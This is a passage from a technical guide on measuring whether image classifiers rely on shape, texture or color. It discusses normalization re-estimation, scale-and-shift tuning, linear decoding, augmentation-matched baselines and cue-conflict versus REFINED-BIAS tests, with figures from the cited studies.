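mean used = (N × training mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images and N sets how much the training mean counts. They mix the variance, the square of the SD, in the same way. Including the training values makes the estimates steadier but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. They report that N = 0 works well with 100 or more images, and N = 0 is the better choice for a diagnostic test.

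The same statistics offer a partial answer to an earlier problem, how to tell whether a control transformation makes images as unfamiliar as the test transformation does. For one channel, Schneider and colleagues measure the squared distance between the old and new statistics as:

distance² = ((new mean − old mean) / old SD)² + (new SD / old SD − 1)²

For the channel that the blur silenced, the distance is (−3/2)² + (−3/4)², or about 2.8. Averaged across the network, the distance closely followed the error within each family of corruptions. A tester could choose a control's strength so that its average distance matches the test transformation's. This would probably be better than matching pixel differences, because the distance is based on the model's responses. But a channel's statistics also shift when the evidence it responds to disappears, so the distance does not measure unfamiliarity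 alone.

### Models that this method does not suit

Most vision transformers have no stored statistics to replace, because they use layer normalization, which calculates a new mean and SD for every input across all the numbers that describe it. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (2022) notes that methods based on batch normalization therefore don't apply, and tunes the layers' scale and shift instead. Layer normalization already cancels a change that shrinks all the numbers equally, but not one that shrinks only those carrying fine detail.

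Tuning these layers without labels may improve accuracy very little. *Uniformity First* (2025) tried it on a model trained on images and text, and average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 23.1% to 23.9%. Small updates to the model's other weights raised it to 27.1%, but after changing those weights, a tester can no longer say that the learned features stayed fixed.

Group normalization, which some CNNs use, calculates statistics separately for each image over groups of channels. Schneider and colleagues compared ResNet-50s by mean corruption error, which expresses a model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's. It was 76.7 with ordinary batch normalization, 72.4 with group normalization and 62.2 with re-estimated batch normalization. They infer that the shift still degrades the group-normalized network, but in a form that is harder to correct.

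Re-estimation can make a model less accurate even if it has batch normalization. *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that re-estimation sharply increased the errors of ResNets from CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions. This may be because CLIP was trained on broader data and in much larger batches. Schneider and colleagues found no benefit for large networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

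A tester should therefore first re-estimate the statistics on ordinary photographs with the same batch size. Accuracy should barely change. If it falls, re-estimation is doing harm, and a failure to recover on transformed images means little. Batch size also matters for methods that then tune scale and shift without labels. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) found that one such method became much worse on a batch-normalized ResNet-50 with fewer than eight images per batch, while networks with group or layer normalization remained stable.

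### Tuning only the scale and shift

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) mostly compare ways of training on stylized images and edge maps, but one experiment uses labels to adapt an already trained network. They first trained a ResNet-18 with group normalization on 20 ImageNet classes, which they call ImageNet20, and it classified about 87% of ordinary validation images correctly.

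They then froze every filter and the final layer, and tuned only the scale and shift in the normalization layers. They trained a separate copy of the network for each corruption, making 50 passes through corrupted training images and choosing the strength at random each time. They tested each copy on validation images with the same corruption, and did the same with stylized images. Accuracies are in percent.

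| Test images | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.28 | 82.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 42.96 | 77.3 |
| Frost | 66.62 | 81.02 |
| Pixelation | 78.54 | 87.02 |
| Stylized | 42.0 | 68.0 |

The network had lost about 44 points under Gaussian blur, and tuning recovered 34 of them, so its fixed filters evidently pick up a good deal of evidence from blurred images. This recovery does not by itself show that the original drop was mostly distribution-shift fragility.

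That does not follow, because tuning on stylized images also made the network classify more images by shape and fewer by texture. Mummadi and colleagues tested it on 400 cue-conflict images, and it chose the class of the shape for 63 of them before the tuning and 130 afterward. Only 100 of the images had a texture from one of the 20 classes, and the number of those it classified by texture fell from 39 to 13.

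Tuning had changed what the network relied on. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that a CNN trained on ordinary images learns shape-based features but gives them little weight. If so, the original network failed on stylized images largely because it relied on texture, and it recovered because tuning gave more weight to shape. The 26 points it recovered would then reflect its earlier reliance on texture rather than fragility under distribution shift.

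The tuned network may also have given more shape answers because it was more used to the look of the cue-conflict images, which style transfer also produced. That does not readily explain why its texture answers fell by two thirds, so a change in reliance remains the better explanation.

This can happen without any change to the filters. For example, suppose a network's score for "cat" is 0.9 times a fur response plus 0.1 times a response to pointed ears. Tuning then divides the fur channel's scale by nine and multiplies the ear channel's scale by nine. The score is now 0.1 times the fur response plus 0.9 times the ear response, so the network recognizes cats mainly by their ears instead of their fur.

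Scale and shift can do more than reweight finished features, because each layer combines the outputs of the one before, and rescaling early channels changes what later filters respond to. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the other weights at their random starting values. Tuning only scale and shift, less than 1% of the parameters, gave an 866-layer network 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 200-layer network reached 32% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.5%. Tuning worked partly by setting the scale of between a quarter and a half of the channels close to zero, which switched them off.

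The tester should therefore compare recovery after this kind of tuning with a baseline from an untrained network of the same architecture, tuned the same way on the same transformed images for just as long. Only accuracy above that baseline shows that the original model's learned filters helped. For a 20-class task, the baseline could be well above chance, since even a 14-layer random network reached 48% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

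The baseline shows whether the learned filters helped, but not whether the model switched to other evidence. To find that out, the tester also needs to measure which features the adapted model relies on. If the model regains accuracy on stylized images but still classifies cue-conflict images by texture as often as before, fragility becomes a more plausible explanation. Mummadi and colleagues report cue-conflict answers only for the network tuned on stylized images, so it is unknown whether tuning on blurred images caused a similar change.

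For Gaussian blur, re-estimation recovered about 2% of the loss in Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50, while labeled tuning recovered 78% in Mummadi and colleagues' network. The two studies used different networks, numbers of classes and kinds of normalization, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap would make sense if blurred images contain plenty of evidence that these networks can detect but normally give little weight. Running both methods on one network would test this.

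### Decoding shape and texture from frozen features

The third method freezes the network's features and trains a new linear classifier on them. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. If it can learn to classify transformed images from these features, the features still separate the classes.

Retraining only the final layer usually involves more parameters than tuning scale and shift, but in one respect it is a smaller change, because a linear classifier cannot build new features in the earlier layers. A ResNet-50 has about 2 million parameters in its final layer and about 53,000 scales and shifts. When Frankle and colleagues trained only the final layer of their random 200-layer network, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 2.7%, compared with 32% when they trained only scale and shift.

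A new classifier trained on the frozen features can use features that the original classifier neglected. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed cue-conflict images to an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then trained one linear classifier on the frozen features to name the shape and another to name the texture. They tested both on images made from photographs and textures not used in training. The table gives the percentage of images for which each answer matched the shape or the texture. Random guessing would get 6.25%.

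| Network | Own answers: shape | Own answers: texture | Decoded: shape | Decoded: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3 | 32.1 | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

Both networks' answers usually matched texture rather than shape, but shape was easy to decode from their last convolutional features. In AlexNet, shape was even easier to decode than texture. A property can therefore be present in a model's features without having much influence on its answers.

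How well shape can be decoded also depends on the layer. Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's later layers and after the ResNet-50 averaged its features over all positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. The ResNet-50's own final layer receives only the averaged features, so it could not have used all the shape information that the new classifier found before averaging.

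High decoding accuracy may also owe little to training, because random filters respond differently to different images too. A follow-up study, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), tested untrained networks on images of large letters made up of small ones, where the large letter counts as shape and the small ones as texture. A classifier using features from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. With features from an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. On another dataset, a classifier decoded color perfectly from both untrained networks. These are not the images in the table, so subtracting these accuracies from the table's would be meaningless. The right baseline is the same classifier, trained on the same images, with features from an untrained copy of the network.

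In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) included this baseline. They trained a small read-out network to draw an object's silhouette from frozen features. Their score divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover, so 100% is a perfect match. With a one-layer read-out, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 70.6% and an untrained one scored 48.0%. Training the whole network for the task gave 80.2%, so ImageNet training achieved about 70% of the improvement over random filters that full training did.

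A three-layer read-out raised the untrained network's score to 58.0% and the ImageNet-trained network's score to 79.8%. A more powerful read-out learns more of the task itself, so the tester should keep it simple and always use the same one on the untrained network.

Islam and colleagues also used pairs of images that share a shape or a texture to estimate how many of the network's 2,048 final channels encode shape and how many encode texture. In one training run, the estimate rose from 268 to 363 for shape and fell from 872 to 667 for texture. The method counted those first 268 shape channels before the network had learned much, so most of the final count could reflect this baseline.

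On stylized images, the read-out for the ImageNet-trained network scored 45.7%, less than the untrained network had scored on ordinary photographs. The features may no longer have contained the silhouette, or the read-out may have failed because it had learned from ordinary photographs and the features of stylized images were unfamiliar to it. This is the same ambiguity as before. To find out whether the information survives, the tester has to both train and test the read-out on transformed images.

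## Accounting for the augmentations a model was trained with

Retraining and adaptation make transformed images familiar to a model after its original training. But many models were already trained on similar images, because training programs routinely use augmentation, which means randomly cropping, recoloring, blurring or cutting up the training images. So if one model keeps more of its accuracy than another in a suppression test, it may rely less on the suppressed property, or it may have been trained on more images like those in the test.

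Burgert and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. When they divided images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares, the network trained with a basic recipe kept 27.6% of its accuracy and the one trained with a modern recipe kept 61.8%. The gap was nearly as wide when they counted the highest-scoring category as the answer (36.1% and 66.5%).

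They suggest that the modern training recipe encourages a network to use more than local patterns. But they warn that results for pretrained models may reflect a resemblance between the test and the augmentations. For example, they compare the patch shuffle test to Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image.

The basic recipe makes 100 passes through the training images and changes them only with random crops and horizontal flips. The modern recipe makes 600 passes and adds random color and geometric changes. It also erases a random rectangle in a quarter of the images, blends pairs of images, and uses CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

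CutMix seems the most likely of these to help a network withstand patch shuffling, since both put fragments of objects in the wrong surroundings, with sharp straight borders. Burgert and colleagues compiled training records for twelve networks. The eight whose records list CutMix kept between 43.7% and 75.8% of their accuracy under the fine shuffle, while the other four kept between 21.7% and 42.3%. Random erasing, a close relative of Cutout, is less clearly linked to retained accuracy, since MobileNetV3 was trained with it and kept the least of all twelve. With only twelve networks, which also differ in architecture, this comparison can't establish that CutMix caused the difference, especially as four of the eight CutMix networks are transformers.

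Familiarity with the borders alone does not explain the gap between the two ResNet-50s. In Burgert and colleagues' control test, which added only the borders of an 8 by 8 shuffle to intact photographs, the basic network scored 54.0% and the modern one 55.4%. On the shuffled images, they scored 6.9% and 34.4%. The modern network may instead have learned to recognize objects from fragments, which would be a kind of exposure but could also be a real change in what it needs from an ordinary photograph.

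### How narrow exposure can be

Training a model on one kind of image distortion may not help it with another. In a study comparing people and networks, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted images from sixteen broad categories. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. These look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

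Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped networks recognize images with a kind they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every distortion except one of the two noises, so each had seen the other noise. The networks scored 11 to 14% on the noise left out of their training, where guessing gives 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

A tester learns little from a model description that lists "noise" among the augmentations, because two models with that description may have had very different exposure to the noise in the test.

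An augmentation can also resemble a test transformation that has a different name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on small photographs with various augmentations, none of them a blur, and tested the networks on motion blur. Augmentations that overlaid shifted or warped copies of an image still helped a great deal, while color changes did not help at all. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look like a blur, so networks trained with them had in effect seen blurred images during training.

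### Measuring how close an augmentation comes to the test

Mintun and colleagues propose a measure of this similarity, the minimal sample distance. It uses a separate network, trained with only the default augmentation, to describe each image by the responses of its last hidden layer. The effect of a transformation t is the average change it causes in those responses:

f(t) = average over images x of [responses to t(x) − responses to x]

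They compute this for many random versions of the test corruption and average the results. Then they draw a large number of random augmentations from the training recipe, compute f for each, and keep the distance of the closest one:

minimal sample distance = min over augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f of the corruption‖

Suppose the responses consist of only two numbers, and a test blur changes them by (3, 0) on average. One augmentation recipe changes them by (3, 0) in a tenth of its images and by (0, 4) in the rest. Its average change is (0.3, 3.6), which is 4.5 away from the blur's, but its minimal sample distance is zero.

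The minimum distance is the better choice because even rare exposure to a corruption in training can be enough to keep error on it low. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. Error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images contained the noise, even though the distance between the averages grew steadily as the noise became rarer.

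They tested the measure using nine basic image changes, five geometric and four that alter color. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations and tested it on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for compression and 0.27 for brightness.

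To check whether a baseline is matched, a tester can calculate the distance from each model's training recipe to the test transformation, at every strength used. Both calculations need the same network to describe the images and the same number of sampled augmentations, because the distance is a minimum over those samples and drawing more can only lower it. Mintun and colleagues used 100 images, 100 versions of the corruption and 100,000 augmentations. Choosing different images and corruptions typically changed a distance by about 5%, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence of a mismatch.

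If the model that keeps more accuracy also has a clearly smaller distance, its advantage may come from exposure. If the distances are about equal, exposure is a less likely explanation. The evidence for the measure is a ranking, so it gives no threshold for "equal". To make the comparison more concrete, a tester could train a dozen small networks with different augmentations and plot retained accuracy against distance. A model far above the trend keeps more accuracy than its exposure would predict. The plot would also show whether the measure works for the chosen transformation, which matters for grayscale and patch shuffle because Mintun and colleagues did not test the measure on them.

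The measure has other gaps. It placed a new kind of pixel noise far from impulse noise, although the two are conceptually similar and training that helped with one often helped with the other. Mintun and colleagues also left out augmentations that blend images, because these change the labels too. CutMix also changes the labels, so it is hard to settle the case of the two ResNet-50s with this measure.

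Testing on deliberately dissimilar images is a useful check for the same problem. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, while holding the average difficulty for an ordinary network about the same. Two augmentation methods had nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, with 49.2% for AugMix, which combines many simple changes, and 49.3% for Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches. On the new corruptions, AugMix had an error of 52.4%. Patch Gaussian had 56.6%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network's 57.7%, so almost all of its benefit had depended on the choice of test.

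### Separating exposure from a change in reliance

Augmentation often changes both how familiar a model is with transformed images and which features it relies on. For example, training on stylized images makes networks give more shape answers and makes them more robust to noise and blur. The robustness may come from the greater use of shape, or it may come from practice with many styles, with the extra shape answers as a side effect.

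Mummadi and colleagues separated these explanations by raising the number of shape answers another way. They trained a ResNet-18 on edge maps, which keep outlines and remove texture but all look much the same. They compared it with networks trained on stylized photographs and on several mixtures of the two. All these networks then trained further on ordinary photographs together with the altered images. They and a network trained only on photographs all reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on 15 corruptions.

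| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.69 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.55 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96 |

The edge-trained network gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylized photographs, but it was less robust than the network trained on photographs alone. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the shape answers were mostly a byproduct. The table also does not support the idea that robustness comes from avoiding texture, whether or not the network uses shape. The most robust network gave 13 texture answers, while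 the less robust stylized mixtures gave 5 or 6.

In one of their results, a suppression test missed a change in texture reliance that cue-conflict images showed clearly. A network that relies less on texture should lose less accuracy under Gaussian blur. The edge-trained network gave fewer than half as many texture answers on the cue-conflict images as the ordinary one, but scored 44.5% on blurred images, barely more than the ordinary network's 43.0%. Blur also softens edges, which may have offset the benefit of relying less on texture.

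The comparison was not fully controlled. In the second stage, Mummadi and colleagues gave the edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of the photographs, but they did not reduce the weight of the stylized photographs. They also randomly changed the edge-trained network's internal feature statistics during training, but not the ordinary network's. In two networks, a ResNet-18 with batch normalization and a MobileNetV2, edge maps produced fewer shape answers than stylization. But in all four additional architectures, edge training produced more shape answers than ordinary training and lowered corruption accuracy, though in one case by only half a point.

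Even standard ImageNet augmentation affects which features a model relies on. Its random crops can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Hermann and colleagues reasoned that such crops make an object's outline a less reliable cue because they show different parts of the object. They measured shape bias, the share of answers matching a cue-conflict image's shape among those matching either its shape or its texture. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% when trained with random crops and 28.4% with center crops. Three other architectures also had a higher shape bias with center crops.

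Hermann and colleagues then kept the random crops and applied other augmentations to half of the training images. Shape bias rose to 25.8% with color distortion, 25.2% with blur and 30.7% with noise. Cutout raised it only to 21.4%, an increase that could be due to chance. Combining color distortion, blur and noise gave 36.1%, and restricting the crops to at least 64% of the image raised that to 48.7%. Applying the augmentations to three quarters of the images gave 55.2%, and tripling the length of training gave 62.2%.

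Training a network with blur makes blurred test images more similar to its training data and, according to these results, also makes it rely less on texture. Its better score on a blur test mixes both effects. Training length matters too, which complicates the comparison of the two ResNet-50s because one trained for six times as long as the other. Accuracy also complicates comparisons across Hermann and colleagues' series, since it fell on ordinary photographs from 76.6% for the first network to 71.1% for the last.

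### Building a matched comparison

An augmentation-matched baseline was trained on images as similar to the test images as those used to train the model under study. The strictest version is a pair of new networks that have the same exposure to such images and the same accuracy on ordinary images, and differ only in whether the property predicts the class in their training data. The tester could build such a pair for color in the flower classifier as follows.

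1. Copy the original model's architecture, augmentations, number of training images and training length. If its training included gray copies, include the same share of them.
2. Choose a set of hue rotations, such as twelve equal steps around the color wheel. For one network, draw a rotation at random for every image, so that a daffodil may be any color. For the other, draw one rotation for each flower species and always use it, so that daffodils might always be blue. Use every rotation about equally often in both training sets. Both networks then see similarly strange colors, but color is a useful clue only for the second.
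3. Train several copies of each with different random numbers.
4. Compare their accuracy on new photographs with rotated hues, following each network's own rule. The second network may do better because it has an extra clue. If so, the tester can restrict the comparison to photographs that all the networks classify correctly, as Mummadi and colleagues did for shuffled images. This leaves only the easier photographs, so the result should say so.
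5. Convert the test images to gray and compare how much accuracy each network loses.

The difference between the two networks' accuracy losses depends on how useful color was in training. If both lose thirty points on the gray test, something other than color reliance is causing the drop. If one loses five points and the other forty, the test can detect color reliance, and the original model's loss becomes easier to interpret. That loss is still only a rough guide, since the original model may rely on color less than the second network does, or in a different way.

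The same idea works for texture. Two networks can train on photographs stylized with the same set of paintings, one with a random painting for each photograph and the other with a fixed painting for each class.

A comparison that takes less compute is to retrain with one suspected cause removed at a time. For the two ResNet-50s, this would mean repeating the modern recipe without CutMix. If the new network still kept about 60% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, CutMix would not be the explanation. If it kept only 30%, CutMix would matter, but it could have worked either by making fragments familiar or by changing what the network relies on. Grid distortion could help separate these possibilities, since an advantage that appeared with patch shuffle but not with grid distortion would point to familiarity with fragments.

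### Exposing the model from the start

A team that has not yet trained its model can include images transformed in the same way as the test images in its training data. Hase and colleagues did the equivalent with models that classify text. For every input in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points. How words were removed, such as by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder, made almost no difference after this training, though it had made a large difference before.

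The equivalent for an image classifier would be to add a gray copy of every training photograph. The advantage over a retraining control is that the team tests the same model it will use. However, the team learns nothing from this about a model already in use.

The more serious objection is that the exposure can change reliance. Hase and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence fell when they removed the words that seemed most important to its answer. With one way of choosing the words, the fall was up to 24 points smaller in models trained on incomplete texts than in ordinary models. They attribute such differences to distorted scores in the ordinary models, which had not been trained on incomplete texts. That is plausible, but the fall may also have been smaller because the models trained on incomplete texts had learned to depend less on any one word.

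A flower classifier trained with gray copies may still rely on color whenever color is present, so a daffodil under blue light could fool it. To check for this, the tester has to change the color instead of removing it. A team should prefer gray copies if it wants to preserve the model's normal use of color, and random hues if it wants to discourage that use.

Some tests of vision transformers (ViTs) can avoid unfamiliar filler. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of removing parts of an image. They painted the removed squares black for a ResNet-50, because a CNN needs a complete grid of pixels, and left the patches out for a ViT. Both networks were trained with only random crops and flips, so their augmentations did not differ, though the rest of their training may have.

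By the time a quarter of the image was blacked out, the ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with the original object. With half blacked out, it increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because the black squares resembled those objects. The ViT's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when they changed, the new class was usually close in meaning to the original, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

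Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half of the patches missing from the training images. The ResNet-50 became much more stable, while the ViT behaved almost as before. If training on a transformation hardly changes how a model responds to it, unfamiliarity was probably not a major cause of the original response.

Leaving out patches is useful for testing whether a model needs a particular region of the image, such as whether a skin-lesion classifier needs the healthy skin around the lesion. It can't remove color or texture from the remaining patches.

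### When the training recipe is not public

All of these comparisons require knowing how a model was originally trained, and that information is often incomplete. Burgert and colleagues downloaded all their networks except the basic ResNet-50 pretrained from timm, a popular library of vision models. The library has no central record of training settings, so they had to piece them together from papers, code and model descriptions. For some models, they could establish that training used CutMix but not how strongly it was applied.

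The training images can be a bigger unknown than the augmentations. One of the twelve networks was trained on 400 million captioned images, and another on 300 million images. Collections of that size may well include gray photographs, drawings and blurry snapshots, so a model may have been trained on a transformation that no one applied on purpose. The minimal sample distance can't measure this exposure, because the tester has nothing to sample from.

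The tester can choose transformations unlikely to resemble anything in the training set, as the LAION-C benchmark does with its synthetic distortions. The tester can also suppress one property, such as color, in several visually different ways, because the training images are less likely to have covered all of them equally. If a model stays accurate on gray images but loses accuracy when colors are muted or shuffled, it may handle gray images well only because it saw many gray photographs in training.

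When a model's training recipe is undisclosed, a tester can get some idea of the effect of a suspected augmentation by training a second model, whose recipe is known, with and without it and measuring how much retained accuracy changes. If the change is as large as the gap between the first model and its rival, the gap is not good evidence of a difference in reliance. If the change is much smaller, that augmentation is a less likely explanation, but the first model may have had some other exposure that the tester did not try. The report should list the known augmentations, mark the rest as unknown, and describe the result as retained accuracy without attributing it to reliance.

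## Comparing reliance on shape and texture

Differences in training make it hard to say that one model relies on a property more than another does. Comparing shape and texture within a single model avoids part of this problem, but it requires different operations, such as shuffling image patches to suppress shape and blurring to suppress texture. One cannot tell from their settings how much blurring is as strong as a given amount of shuffling.

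The best-known comparison concerns CNNs trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks favor texture over shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that they depend mostly on local shape, and Jiang and colleagues then concluded that they depend more on texture. All three tested a ResNet-50, so the disagreement probably comes more from the tests than from the networks.

### Making shape and texture disagree

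Geirhos and colleagues turned to cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, because unfamiliarity could explain their networks' failures on silhouettes and edge drawings. The cue-conflict test measures whether a network answers "cat" or "elephant" rather than whether it fails to recognize the image.

They added 48 photographs of textures, such as an animal's fur or a crowd of bottles, to their 160 photographs of objects, with three textures per category. All four networks classified the textures correctly too, so each network could recognize both sources of a combined image.

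To combine them, Geirhos and colleagues used iterative style transfer, which changes an image's pixels in small steps. It continues until a pretrained network's responses match the object photograph in their layout and the texture photograph in their overall statistics. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They left out the 80 in which both categories were the same and calculated:

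shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

This is stronger evidence of texture use than a drop in accuracy would be, because a network that merely malfunctions on strange images would not be expected to favor the category that matches the texture.

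Geirhos and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, ten people told to answer by shape gave almost the same results as people given neutral instructions, and ten others told to answer by texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Either people find shape hard to ignore, or they found these textures hard to name. The second control avoided style transfer by cutting a texture photograph to the outline of an object and placing it on a white background. People again showed a shape bias, and the networks showed a weaker texture bias than before.

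### What the shape-bias score leaves out

A cue-conflict test measures which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture disagree, not how much its accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on either cue. Suppose a network gives a category 6 points if the texture matches and 4 if the shape matches, then picks the category with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 6 points as an elephant and 4 as a cat, so the network classifies it as an elephant. The same happens on every image where the cues conflict, so the network's shape bias is zero. But if a filter removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 4 points and every other category gets none. The network therefore loses no accuracy when only one cue is removed, even though it always follows texture when the two conflict.

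The score also excludes every answer that matches neither cue. These made up 39% of a ResNet-50's answers in Hermann and colleagues' test. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial share of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the second is far better at using both. Shape bias can also rise because a model has become worse at texture and no better at shape.

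They also object to limiting the possible answers. If a network's top three labels for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", a test that allows only cats and dogs counts the answer as "cat". Limiting the answers makes little difference for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias was 22% with limited answers and 18% or 19% with all 1,000 labels (their two tables differ).

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

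Burgert and colleagues argue that the images themselves favor texture, regardless of the network. The transferred texture brings color with it, and sometimes parts of outlines. It covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence across the image gets much more evidence for the texture's category. The networks' preference for texture weakened in the control with cut-out textures, where only the object carried the texture. This result fits the objection but does not prove it, because the cut-outs also had sharper outlines than the style-transfer images.

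They object to the human results because participants answered by clicking icons that showed the categories as silhouettes. Anyone who was unsure could have matched the outline in the image to the one on the icon.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, so part of the human shape bias may reflect how hard the textures were to recognize. The imbalance can also favor texture, as in one of the paper's examples, where an elephant's texture overwhelms the shape of a keyboard.

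For the networks, the same argument is partly circular. When Kim and colleagues limited the possible answers, CNNs named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%, on average. The low figure for shape may mean that style transfer damaged the shapes, or that the networks make little use of shape, as Geirhos and colleagues claimed. Style transfer also uses a neural network's responses to define texture, so the resulting images may contain exactly what another network would treat as texture, whether or not a person would.

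### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. They chose ten classes that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognize by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images of each. For a shape image, they isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them so that no outline or visible grid remains. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

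The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank of the correct class

First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Each network gets one such score for shape and one for texture.

The ordinary ResNet-50 scored nearly the same for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568). The BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scored 0.052 for shape and 0.719 for texture. This is reassuring because a network that sees only tiny patches should fail on contours and succeed on texture.

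Scoring shape and texture separately also clarifies some puzzling cases. One ResNet-50, trained to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it, had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images. On REFINED-BIAS, its shape score was only 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's. Its high shape bias evidently did not come from an unusual ability to recognize contours.

However, white contours on black look a lot like the edge drawings that led Geirhos and colleagues to try cue conflict. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs correctly classified an average of 46% of their shape images and 63% of their texture images, compared with 4% for shape and 21% for texture in cue-conflict images when all labels were allowed. The successes show that an unfamiliar look doesn't always prevent recognition, but the failures could still reflect either the unfamiliar look or weak reliance on the cue being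 tested.

The near-even result for ResNet-50 also depends on the choice of classes, because the shape score comes from classes such as hourglasses and the texture score from classes such as strawberries. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, their measure no longer detected the shifts toward shape that they expected from several kinds of training. REFINED-BIAS also measures what a network can do with each cue alone, which is closer to decoding than to feature reliance. A network that can recognize an hourglass from its contours may still use something else to classify a photograph of one.

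### Suppressing shape and texture separately

Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy fell on ordinary photographs. They used 800 images, 50 from each of sixteen categories. Each of their twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph and answered by clicking a category name, which avoids the problem with the icons. The table gives retained accuracy in percent, using their stricter rule for counting a network's answers and no correction for chance.

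| | Global shape (3 by 3 shuffle) | Local shape (6 by 6 shuffle) | Texture (bilateral filter) | Color (grayscale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
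| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased toward texture and depend mainly on local shape, although training can reduce that dependence. They suggest that local shape may also explain the cue-conflict results, since the transferred textures contain some local shape.

The ranking is consistent, with all twelve networks and the human participants losing the most accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle. Such different observers may all have done worst on the shuffle because it destroyed more evidence than the other operations did.

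The basic ResNet-50 lost 72.4% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, about three times the human loss of 23.7%. Under the bilateral filter it lost 20.5%, about ten times the human loss of 2.1%. The shuffle caused the larger loss, but compared with people, the network is more unusual in its response to texture suppression. Although people are not a neutral baseline, the comparison shows how easily the ranking can change with the scale.

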